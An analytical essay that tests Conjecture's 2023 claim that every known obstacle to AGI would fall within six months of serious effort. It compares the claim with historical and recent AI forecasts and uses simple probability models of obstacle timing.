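# Can the remaining obstacles to AGI be cleared quickly and on schedule? The six-month claim and its tests

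## The 2023 claim that every remaining obstacle would fall within six months

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several large companies are trying to build it. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes experts arguing over whether AGI is decades away or already here. Much of the disagreement is about obstacles, meaning abilities that AI systems lack, or resources that developers lack, that are needed to build AGI. The wait could be long if some of these obstacles require a scientific discovery, but very short if engineers with enough money can clear all of them.

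*AGI in sight*, posted by the London AI safety company Conjecture on its website on 18 February 2023, is one of the bluntest statements of the short-wait view. It says that Conjecture knew of no obstacle to AGI that it expected to last more than six months once people put effort into removing it. It also gives AGI a "significant probability" of arriving in less than five years, that is, by February 2028. The post warns that nobody knew how to make such systems safe, that companies were racing to build them anyway, and that humans were losing. The page names only the company as author, but people usually credit the post to Andrea Miotti and Gabriel Alfour, both then at Conjecture.

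### Models, agents and benchmarks

The post appeared less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and large language models like the one behind ChatGPT made its claim thinkable. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), that takes in text and produces more text. Training happens in stages. Developers first cut an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then feed the model a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is near zero when p is near one and grows as p shrinks. An automatic procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model picks up grammar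 and geography as by-products of better prediction, without anyone programming them in.

After this stage, a model can reliably do little except continue text, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. A later method, which became central only after Conjecture's post, uses problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training reinforces the successful ones.

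A plain chatbot answers one message at a time, while an AI agent carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score can mean less than it seems to. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* cites Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers.

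A person's "timeline" is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, usually given as a median date or the probability that it arrives by some date.

### What Conjecture wrote

Conjecture's argument for the six-month claim is short. Five years earlier, it wrote, many obstacles stood on what its staff thought was the path to AGI, but systems had since appeared that seemed to remove them. It listed three powerful agents: Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat the human baseline on 57 Atari games; Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play games, caption pictures and move a robot arm; and DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. It also listed robots, along with models that handle pictures or sound as well as text, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and the speech recogniser Whisper. Conjecture also asserted that AI was already superhuman at just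 about any task for which people could define a benchmark, or would bother to.

Robotics was the weakest entry. The writers at first cited only Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots. When a reader objected that robotics was moving more slowly than the rest of machine learning, one of the writers agreed and added three better examples, including RT-1, a Google model for controlling robots.

Readers criticized the remark about benchmarks more strongly, and one called it simply false. Another pointed out a selection effect: researchers tend to build benchmarks for problems on which they think a machine has a chance. This reader suggested considering instead all the paid work that could be scored but that no AI was doing. The objection is a good one, because a list of benchmarks that AI has beaten includes only problems that somebody chose to turn into benchmarks, and those are probably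 the easier ones.

A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of durations. Several hard things had happened within five years, which is equally consistent with each taking six months or with each taking three years while different teams worked in parallel. To support the six-month figure, the writers needed start and end dates for each advance, and they gave neither. They acknowledged at the end that the post does not go deeply into their reasons, and they told readers to treat it as biased because they worked at a company that others could see as a competitor of the AI laboratories.

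### What would count against it

The sentence stating the claim has so many negatives that, read literally, it means the reverse of what was intended, though readers had no trouble understanding it. More importantly, the six months begin only "after efforts are invested to take it down", and the post doesn't specify how much effort is required or who must make it.

The six-month claim is hard to test because a defender can dispute what counts as serious effort. If a laboratory spends two years on a problem and fails, the defender can answer that the effort was half-hearted or that the serious work began last spring. A fair test has to define effort in advance, for instance as a dedicated and well-funded team with a known starting date. The claim implies that problems that already had such a team in February 2023 should have been solved by about August of that year, so any that were not would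 count against it.

Conjecture's own post describes a possible exception. A few lines below the claim, in a passage about safety, Conjecture complained that language models constantly make things up, that stopping this is really hard, and that nobody knew how to do it at scale. Laboratories were certainly trying. So either a machine that invents facts can still be an AGI, or Conjecture itself did not expect this obstacle to fall quickly. Conjecture could defend the first option by arguing that truthfulness is a safety problem, separate from capability. But that position is awkward, because an employee who made things up all day would hardly be considered skilled. One reader also took the general unreliability of these models as a sign that something fundamental was still missing.

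The claim covers only the obstacles the writers had in mind, so an obstacle that nobody had noticed by February 2023 cannot refute it. Such an obstacle could still delay AGI by many years, so the claim could be true even if anyone who relied on it for a date got the date badly wrong. Because Conjecture published no list, an outsider who points to a stubborn problem cannot show that the writers had been thinking of it. The best available substitute is to look at problems that were widely known at the time and assume that people who work on AI for a living knew about them.

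Testing the claim also requires a definition of "overcome". In the discussion that followed, two readers described the self-driving car industry in the same month. One called it a failure after billions of dollars of investment, and the other answered that driverless cars were already on the road in a few cities. The standard for overcoming an obstacle could be a working demonstration, a benchmark score, or a product that does the job everywhere with a tolerable error rate. A working demonstration can come years before such a product, so the choice of standard can decide the result of the test.

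Finally, the claim was an expectation, which can be reasonable even if it fails in one case. Suppose there were ten independent obstacles, and the writers were 90% sure that each would fall within six months. The chance of all ten falling on time would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The writers could therefore expect each obstacle to fall on time and still expect at least one not to. A single stubborn problem is thus weaker evidence against their judgement than it first appears, though it may be enough to hold up AGI. Several stubborn problems would be stronger evidence.

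The five-year forecast is harder to test because it describes the chance of AGI as "significant" without giving a number. One reader complained about this, and another defended the phrase as meaning at least likely enough to be worth people's attention. The intended probability affects how much the outcome in February 2028 can show. A sceptic might have put the chance of AGI by then at 2%. If "significant" meant 20%, the forecast gave an 80% chance of no AGI by the deadline and the sceptic gave 98%, so that outcome would barely favour the sceptic. If it meant 50%, the same outcome would make the sceptic's forecast look about twice as good. The arrival of AGI on time would favour the five-year forecast by ten to one or more under either reading.

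### Which AGI?

All of this assumes that people would recognise AGI when it arrived, but Conjecture did not define the term. Conjecture held that general AIs already existed and were just not powerful enough to count as "True AGIs". Readers reasonably asked whether a true AGI needed only better scores on the existing tests, or also long-term memory, a continuous train of thought or goals of its own.

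AGI has several definitions in circulation. Google DeepMind uses the term "Exceptional AGI" for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *The Compendium* (2024), a long statement of the case about the dangers of AGI by Conjecture's head Connor Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and two others, says that once AI can do every task a human can do on a computer, it is AGI for practical purposes and can carry out the same AI research that people do. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but DeepMind's sets a very high standard over a wide range and leaves room for some tasks to stay out of reach, while the one in *The Compendium* allows no gaps but is vague about which human the machine has to match.

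A commercial definition is very different from both. Keep the Future Human reports that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. A very useful but quite narrow product could conceivably earn that much.

Readers who replied to Conjecture gave both looser and stricter definitions of AGI. One quoted a glossary that defined it as a machine that behaves intelligently over many domains. Another pointed out that ChatGPT arguably met that definition already, which would make a forecast of AGI within five years rather dull. The strictest definition required a system that could go on to develop far-future technology with no significant human help. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, the oldest proposal in the field, has a version in which a machine must pass as a person in typed conversation, and at least one reader thought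 chatbots had already done so.

A definition of AGI also has to settle whether the term refers to what a system can do or to what people already use it for. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes the two. It predicts that, in most of the futures it considers, superhuman AI will exist before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy. On that view, someone who looks for AGI in employment figures will date it years later than someone who looks at laboratory results.

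The list of obstacles also depends on the definition of AGI. Conjecture counted robots among the advances on the path to AGI. The definitions from DeepMind and *The Compendium* leave out physical work, so they don't require a machine that can tidy a strange kitchen or play football with nine-year-olds, two of the challenges that readers raised. Leaving out physical work removes one of the slower-moving obstacles without solving it. Several readers gave respectable reasons for doing so, saying that the dangers that worried them come from reasoning and planning, and that a clever enough system could get people to do the physical work. But the six-month claim is easier to defend under the newer definitions than under the one Conjecture seems to have had in mind.

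### The request not to name obstacles

Conjecture asked readers with technical knowledge whether they really believed any major obstacles remained that AGI companies could not reliably overcome. It asked those who did to say so in the comments without identifying the obstacles.

The post gives no reason for this, but readers on the two online forums where it also appeared suggested one. To people who think AGI could kill everyone, a correct description of what is missing amounts to directions for building it. One reader argued that a researcher working alone sees only some of the obstacles and discovers the rest slowly, whereas a group that pools its lists can attack all of them at once. Another argued that talking about an obstacle is pointless if you are wrong about it and brings the end closer if you are right.

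Others thought the request did damage. One argued that it encouraged an unhealthy way of forming beliefs, because the post urged readers to question everyone and trust nobody blindly, then asked them to keep the most relevant evidence to themselves. Another doubted that silence would achieve anything, since developers would run into the obstacles anyway. The reply was that people often fail to recognise the obstacles they keep running into, and that stating a problem well can be half the work of solving it. Another objection was that academics and engineers generally do not read such forums for research ideas.

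One case suggests that the silence did not protect much. A reader who had worked on AI on and off since 1979 wrote that he knew of at least one obstacle, but kept it to himself as asked. He later returned to say that there was no longer any point, because someone else had published a long article on the same subject. This is a single case, and other obstacles may have been better kept secrets. Still, ideas about what language models lack were common in 2023. On the second forum, a reader with a new master's degree in machine learning ignored the request, named the handling of unfamiliar situations as an obstacle, and publicly predicted no AGI for twenty years.

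The drawback of keeping the obstacles private is easier to see. A dated list of a few dozen named obstacles would have been the best possible test of the six-month claim, with the first results in by the following autumn. Without one, the claim became very hard to refute just when people were most interested in it. There were ways to make the claim easier to test without publishing the obstacles. One reader proposed that people state only how much time they thought the obstacles would add, and gave about three years as an example. A reader with a four-year timeline asked for a private exchange and promised to use nothing he learned to build AI. The writers could also have published a cryptographic fingerprint of their list, a short code that reveals nothing at the time but can later prove what the list contained, though nobody seems to have done this.

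### How common the view was

Very few people who replied endorsed the claim as it stood. An early commenter said readers should not conclude that the view was common in machine learning, and would have bet that ten authors picked from the field's main conferences could together name more than ten well-defined obstacles of the relevant sort. Another reader guessed that no more than a third of the researchers and engineers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would sign the statement. Nobody had asked them, and even a third would be remarkable support for so strong a claim.

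Several people who replied thought the six-month claim was wrong but still expected AGI soon. One reader, who called the claim absurdly far off the mark, expected AGI in eight or nine years. He cited three DeepMind and OpenAI projects, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and OpenAI Five, each of which had taken well over six months to develop. Another participant took the obstacles into account and still had a timeline of only about ten years, because he did not think they would delay AGI by decades. AGI could be close even if the six-month claim is wrong, since a handful of obstacles that take two or three years each, with teams working on them in parallel, would also lead to AGI within a decade.

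The claim's defenders mostly argued that its critics were poorly placed to judge it. One said that specialists are right about where the bottlenecks are but wrong about how quickly they will be cleared, because few specialists look beyond their own field. Another described meeting language-processing researchers who had struggled with problems for years and felt that ChatGPT had solved many of them overnight. Defenders also cited Google's hurried response to ChatGPT as a case of experts being caught by surprise. These examples show that insiders can underestimate progress, but they don't establish that every remaining obstacle would fall within six months. Even one of the more sympathetic readers conceded that a few obstacles would be incredibly difficult for anybody to overcome in that time, though he thought such obstacles were few and dwindling.

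### What the writers have said since

*The Compendium*, published in October 2024, is the closest thing to a restatement of the claim. In its summary, Leahy and colleagues describe AI progress as "bottlenecked by resources, not insights". This keeps the core of the 2023 position, that getting from present methods to AGI requires no new discovery, but drops the six-month deadline. It may even conflict with that deadline, because a developer that lacks chips or electricity still faces an obstacle, and building a power supply may take much longer than six months. The group also based its case on the observed speed of progress, arguing that nobody has a formal theory of intelligence that could show whether AGI is possible.

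Since then the people involved have put most of their public effort into campaigning. Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that seeks a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He has published a list of public statements that he, Alfour and Leahy made between September 2023 and May 2026, including testimony to committees of the Canadian parliament. The theme throughout is the risk of human extinction. Neither the list nor the summary of *The Compendium* contains the six-month figure or a retraction of it. In May 2026, Miotti was still describing the technology as accelerating beyond anyone's ability to control it. In his *Spectator* article *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, he cited Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit serious security flaws on its own.

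## Others who expected the remaining problems to fall quickly

Researchers expected quick progress on AI before the field had held its first meeting. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, August 1955) called for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire studying how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. It claimed that a well-chosen team could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems by spending the summer on them together. People sometimes retell this more modest claim as a plan to build a thinking machine in one summer.

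They also wrote that the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of existing computers, though the computers of 1955 might also be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes John McCarthy as saying fifty years later that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

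### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was bolder. In a 1957 talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov forty years after the talk. Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite it from his *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which implies a deadline of 1985. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which implies 1980. Machines were nowhere near that capability by either date.

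Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving people face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. Suppose a machine does a hundred times as much bookkeeping per hour as a person, but only twice as much digging. While machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people. Simon's caveat therefore weakens his forecast about jobs but not his forecast about technology.

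Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 and lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote more definitely that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when the problem was still unsolved.

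People often attribute a much more extreme forecast to Minsky. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying so, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. Darrach also misspelt the name of the robot his article was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, though the forecasts he certainly made were also optimistic.

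In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978, at a cost of roughly half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with Newton's only slightly more than that. His view was an early version of the one Leahy and colleagues expressed in 2024, that progress depends more on resources than on insights, though Good was still waiting for one large insight.

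Ben Goertzel, who led the AI company Novamente, came closest to Conjecture's wording because he too made his forecast depend on effort. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", referring to the point at which machines improve themselves too fast for people to follow. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he said at a conference three years later that he had seven years left, but that the original ten applied only "if we really tried". He planned to combine existing approaches to memory, language and learning in one system, and told the audience he needed money and C++ programmers. An enthusiast on an internet forum similarly claimed that all the pieces of a self-improving AI existed and that a well-funded project could assemble them into the design he had in mind in about five years.

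The year 2016 passed without a singularity. Felton (2024) reports Goertzel's later date in *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*. Goertzel can still say that nobody really tried his approach before 2016, so his earlier forecast is hard to test for the same reason as Conjecture's.

### Why the early programmes stalled

Early AI programs mostly worked by search, which means trying sequences of steps until one reached the goal. If a program has b options at each step and needs d steps, there are b to the power d sequences to consider. With ten options at each step, five steps give 100,000 sequences, which is manageable, but twenty steps give 10 to the power 20, which was hopeless on any computer of the time. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. It explains why a program could do well on a simplified puzzle and then fail completely on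 the real problem. McCarthy and colleagues knew in 1955 that trying every possible answer was inefficient, and they listed how to measure the size of a calculation as a question to study, but they had no general way to avoid the explosion.

Programmers could shorten the search with rules of thumb, but they had to supply those rules by hand, and much of what people know is hard to write down. Translation was an early example. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require machines to have some notion of a text's meaning, which might take some time and significant innovation. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The government then cancelled its funding for machine translation projects.

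Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for that research almost disappeared. In Britain, a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to end support for AI at all but two universities. DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut its AI spending at about the same time.

The history gives only limited support to a defender of the six-month claim who blames the failed forecasts on these cuts, arguing that obstacles are unlikely to fall when people stop working on them. Overall AI funding held up better than the best-known cuts suggest, and one historian cited by Muehlhauser calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes". But by then researchers had begun to turn from general problem-solvers to narrow expert programs, partly because the general ones had proved hard to build. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory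 as a student in 1974, remembered explosive growth. When he joined it a few years later, he found that the methods behind the simple demonstrations did not work on larger problems. On this evidence, the difficulty of the problems did at least as much as lack of money to stop the early research programmes.

Hardware mattered more than the Dartmouth group had supposed. At a 1961 meeting, Minsky doubted, but did not rule out, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Shannon suspected at the same meeting that pattern recognition and translation would need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components shared the work. Modern neural networks work roughly like this, although they run on ordinary digital chips. Researchers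 overcame the obstacle he described about half a century later, once they had better training methods, far more data and far more computing power.

By 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. He thought a huge project would achieve little until somebody had the right ideas.

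### Recent claims

Recent optimists mostly think researchers already have the right ideas. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong argued in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* that researchers had captured a surprisingly large part of intelligence with surprisingly little effort, and that a little more effort would capture much more. The writer's median date for AGI was about 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

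That year John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. But knowing how much remains to be discovered is little help in predicting how long the discoveries will take. A short idea can take years to find, and more years to become useful. The neural networks that took over AI after 2011 relied on insights from the 1970s and 1980s that couldn't be put to full use until there was enough data and computing power.

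Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on 4 June 2024, that AGI could arrive by 2027. He compared GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He reasoned that another increase in computing power of the same size should bring another jump of the same size. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", or giving models tools and ways of working that let them use abilities they already have. He accepted that the argument would fail if training data ran out. More than a year remains before his date passes.

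Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that all the obstacles could be solved in principle, but that reasoning, data and hallucination (models making things up) would need new tools and more time. Part of his evidence is now out of date. In July 2024 the best AI score on the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning, was 43%, against 84% for the average person. Two years later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. His complaint that Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination" once in 165 pages is stronger, because a research assistant that kept building on things it had made up would soon be useless.

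The heads of the leading laboratories grew more confident over the following winter. In November 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Lex Fridman that the field was rapidly running out of convincing obstacles. He said that simply extending current trends suggested powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, although a shortage of data or chips could still get in the way. In January 2025 he spoke of it arriving in two to three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said the previous autumn that AGI might come in as little as ten years, but that January he thought it was probably three to five years away. The same month Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", by which he meant AGI as traditionally understood.

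Altman's sentence gives no date, so no missed deadline can disprove it. He claims to know a method, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published it. The later performance of reasoning models gives some indirect evidence. OpenAI had recently shown the first of these, o1 and o3, which it had trained on problems with checkable answers. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast about AI, describes a widespread hope in the industry that skill at mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. During 2025 it became clear that this was mostly not happening. The models improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but that did not enable them to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at one AI company told the podcast that the experience had lengthened his timeline. If Altman was relying on that kind of transfer, he was overconfident, but the 2025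 results do not count against his claim if he expected to train models for each kind of work separately.

### Sholto Douglas and the feedback loop

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, takes the second of these positions more or less openly. He said in a podcast interview that current methods "haven't yet found a problem domain that isn't tractable with sufficient effort". This is the closest of the recent statements to Conjecture's, but Douglas gives no deadline and describes only what researchers have seen so far.

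Douglas had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that models are pretty good at a task if you can give them a good feedback loop for it and struggle if you can't. Feedback is easy to arrange for a computer program, because another program can run its tests. It is much harder to arrange for a business strategy, whose results may take three years to appear and may depend more on luck than on judgement. A sceptic could accept everything Douglas said and still expect slow progress on such work, which makes up a good part of what skilled people do.

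AI systems might learn to build their own feedback loops. Human researchers now find practice tasks for a skill, write the marking schemes and run the training. An AI that could do this for any job it was given would pick up skills at work, as a new employee does. Researchers call that ability continual learning, and current systems largely lack it. Douglas has said that it will probably be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. In the MAD Podcast episode *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), he also said that AI might be two to three years from human-level performance on most tasks done at a computer, which would be between October 2027 and October 2028, counting from the episode's release.

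A former neuroscience researcher made a similar case on a forum in early 2025. He argued that the gaps in language models' abilities, including memory for specific experiences, management of their own thinking, and continual learning, were smaller than they looked. He wrote that existing methods for continual learning were clumsy, but he saw no obvious roadblock to rapid improvement once a few competent teams worked on them full-time. He expected that an AI able to learn anything would exist within five years, and like Conjecture he kept some of the details private. A reader objected that getting from a working prototype to something reliable in the real world often takes years or decades, and cited self-driving cars. The researcher conceded that, without breakthroughs in memory and learning, his kind of AGI might need up to three more years before it did substantial work. This brought his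 position quite close to the reader's, and both imply a timeline much longer than six months.

### The argument from scale

The best argument these people share is historical. Critics have repeatedly said that neural networks could not do something without a new idea, and bigger networks with more data and computing power have then done it. General methods that use more computation have tended to beat methods that experts carefully built around their own knowledge, a pattern researchers call the "bitter lesson". Aschenbrenner's version was that you should never bet against deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

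The growth in computation behind this pattern has been very fast. In early 2025, the computation used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms were also cutting the computation needed for a given result to about a tenth every two years, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Together, these gave about a twelvefold annual increase in effective computation. Over five years, that rate gives an increase of about 250,000 times, close to the estimated difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each large increase keeps removing limits, the next one may remove an obstacle that looks fundamental today.

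Kannegieter objected that deep learning had not broken through every wall, since problems with reasoning, data and hallucination had been there all along. 80,000 Hours also describes the history differently, as a series of methods that each worked very well and then gave diminishing returns. Companies first scaled up text prediction, then training on human preferences, and then reasoning, by training models on checkable problems and letting them compute for longer on each question. 80,000 Hours says the overall trend stayed steady because companies always had something else to scale.

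It is hard to tell from three cases whether the series will continue. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for this situation, the chance of another success after s successes in n tries is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After three successes in three tries, that is 4/5, or 80%, and the chance of three more in a row is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7, or about 57%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the rule assumes that the tries are alike and that nobody knows anything else about them. They are probably also too high, because everyone remembers the methods that worked, while the laboratories' failed candidates mostly go unreported.

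There are also physical limits. 80,000 Hours attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement from reasoning models to longer thinking time, and the world does not have enough chips to repeat an increase of that size for ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds of pages on a hard problem and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information, whereas in text prediction it gets a correction at every word. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning might be only a millionth as computationally efficient as text prediction. If current growth rates continue, by about 2032 AI would also be using so much of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff that it could not keep expanding by taking them from other industries.

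Still, 80,000 Hours has doubts about its own pessimistic explanation, because companies have found something new to scale each time before. The mood changed again in early 2026, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 seemed better at working on their own. The podcast says that this improvement, if it is real, came from training specifically on such tasks.

### Money and motives

Most of these people had something to gain from being believed. The Dartmouth proposal was a request for support. Goertzel ended his 2009 talk by asking for money, and Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on his thesis. Carmack had founded Keen Technologies to build AGI, and the company raised $20 million, according to Thurrott's *John Carmack interview about AGI*. Altman and Amodei run companies that need enormous investment, and Douglas works at one of those companies.

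There is good evidence that this kind of pressure can distort what researchers say. Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher at MIT, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, the field had become locked into ever-increasing exaggeration. But a financial interest doesn't make a forecast false. Someone who sincerely believes that AGI is near has a reason to start a company or a fund, so the belief may have come before the interest.

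Insiders might also deserve extra trust because they see unreleased models, but the size of that advantage varies and may have been small in 2024. Kannegieter cites Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that the company's internal models were not far ahead of those the public could use for free. Readers can reasonably give less weight to an insider's bare confidence, like Altman's, than to an argument outsiders can check, like Aschenbrenner's extrapolation.

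### A date, no new idea, or enough effort

These forecasts are often listed together as predictions that AGI is near, but they include three separate claims: a date, that AGI needs few or no new ideas, and that each problem can be solved once people put enough effort into it. The table shows which of these claims each person made and where things stood in October 2026.

| Who and when | Date | New ideas needed | Effort or other condition | Outcome |
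|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | Summer 1956, for a partial advance | Better programming | A selected group working together | Below McCarthy's expectations |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | 1980 or 1985 | – | – | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation | – | – | Missed |
| Goertzel, 2006 | 2016 | Mainly combining known methods | "If we really tried" | Date missed, effort arguable |
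| LessWrong essay, 2022 | About 2030 (median) | Very little | A little more effort | Open |
| Carmack, 2022 | – | Fewer than six | – | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 2027 | Mostly scale and "unhobbling" | Enough training data | Open |
| Amodei, 2024 | 2026 or 2027 | No convincing blocker | Enough data and chips | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | – | None, if he knows the method | – | Open |
| Douglas, 2025 | 2027 or 2028, for most computer tasks | – | Sufficient effort and good feedback | Open |

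A missed date is weak evidence about the other two claims. If 2027 ends without AGI, Aschenbrenner will have been wrong about the year, but scale could still be enough if data centres took longer to build than he expected. He could also be right about the year for the wrong reasons, if somebody made a great discovery next spring and built AGI by December.

The history of reasoning models contradicts one of the remaining two claims and fits the other. Training on checkable problems was a change of method, so anyone who thought in 2022 that larger text predictors would be enough was mistaken. But researchers looked for a way past a known weakness and found one, as someone who believes in effort would expect. The history also fits Carmack's view that a few more ideas were needed and that they would be simple.

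Only a problem that well-funded teams have long attacked without success would count as evidence against the effort claim. Hallucination, which Conjecture itself described as really hard to stop, may be one. The early programmes are a more serious warning, because able people worked for years on general problem-solving with methods that could not achieve it. More effort on those methods would probably not have helped.

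Conjecture's six-month claim is the effort claim with a time limit on every obstacle, and nobody in the table went that far. Even if Douglas is right that every problem will eventually be solved, Conjecture would be wrong if some of them took six years.

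## What would follow if the claim were true

Even if Conjecture was right that each known obstacle to AGI would be overcome within six months of a serious effort, AGI could still be many years away. The wait depends on how many known obstacles there are, how many of them people can work on at once, and whether there are others nobody has identified yet. Conjecture published no list of obstacles, so any calculation has to start from made-up numbers, but it can still show which of these factors matters most.

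### Ten known obstacles

If ten obstacles each take exactly six months to clear, ten teams that each take one and start on the same day would finish in six months. But if work on each obstacle can't start until the previous one is cleared, the job would take five years. Counted from February 2023, that ends in February 2028, the same date as Conjecture's five-year forecast, though nothing in the post suggests that the forecast was calculated this way.

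In real projects, developers can usually work on some obstacles at the same time but must clear others in order. They can improve a model's vision and its arithmetic in parallel, but they can't find out much about how well it learns on the job until it can keep working for more than a few minutes. The total time therefore depends on the longest chain of obstacles that must be cleared in order. If that chain has four obstacles and each takes six months, the wait is two years, and extra teams cannot shorten it.

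Some obstacles will also take longer than expected. If each of ten independent obstacles has a 90% chance of being cleared on time, the chance of clearing all ten on time is only about 35%. A 90% chance of clearing all ten would require about a 99% chance for each.

A late obstacle might be only a week late, so it helps to model the delays too. A common choice is the exponential distribution, under which an unsolved problem has the same chance of falling next month however long people have already spent on it. That suits a problem that is waiting for somebody to have the right idea. Give each of the ten obstacles an exponential time with a mean of six months, and start work on all of them at once. With ten open, the first falls after 6/10 of a month on average. With nine left, the next falls after another 6/9 of a month, and so on until the last one takes six months by itself. The average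 total is

6 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 17.6 months.

That is nearly three times the average for a single obstacle. The chance that all ten fall within six months is about 1%.

If serious work on ten such obstacles had begun when Conjecture's post appeared, AGI would have been due around August 2024, but it had not arrived by then. Barring bad luck, either there were more than ten obstacles, they had to be solved in order, some took much longer than six months, or nobody had started on them.

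Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher whose median date for AGI is around 2075, suggested a similar model in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He would start from Erlang distributions, which describe the total time for a series of steps whose durations are exponentially distributed. Ten steps with a mean of six months take five years on average, with a standard deviation of about 19 months. Fifty steps take 25 years, with a standard deviation of about three and a half years. The number of steps therefore matters much more than how long any one of them happens to take. Benson-Tilsen proposed mixing distributions with different numbers of steps, and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would need.

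### One obstacle that nobody foresaw

Suppose there is also an eleventh problem that takes ten years and is on nobody's list. If someone happens to be working on it from the start, AGI takes ten years, whether the known obstacles are solved at the same time in six months or one after another in five years. If people discover it only after clearing the others, the total is between ten and a half and fifteen years. In both cases, most of the wait comes from a problem that the six-month claim doesn't cover.

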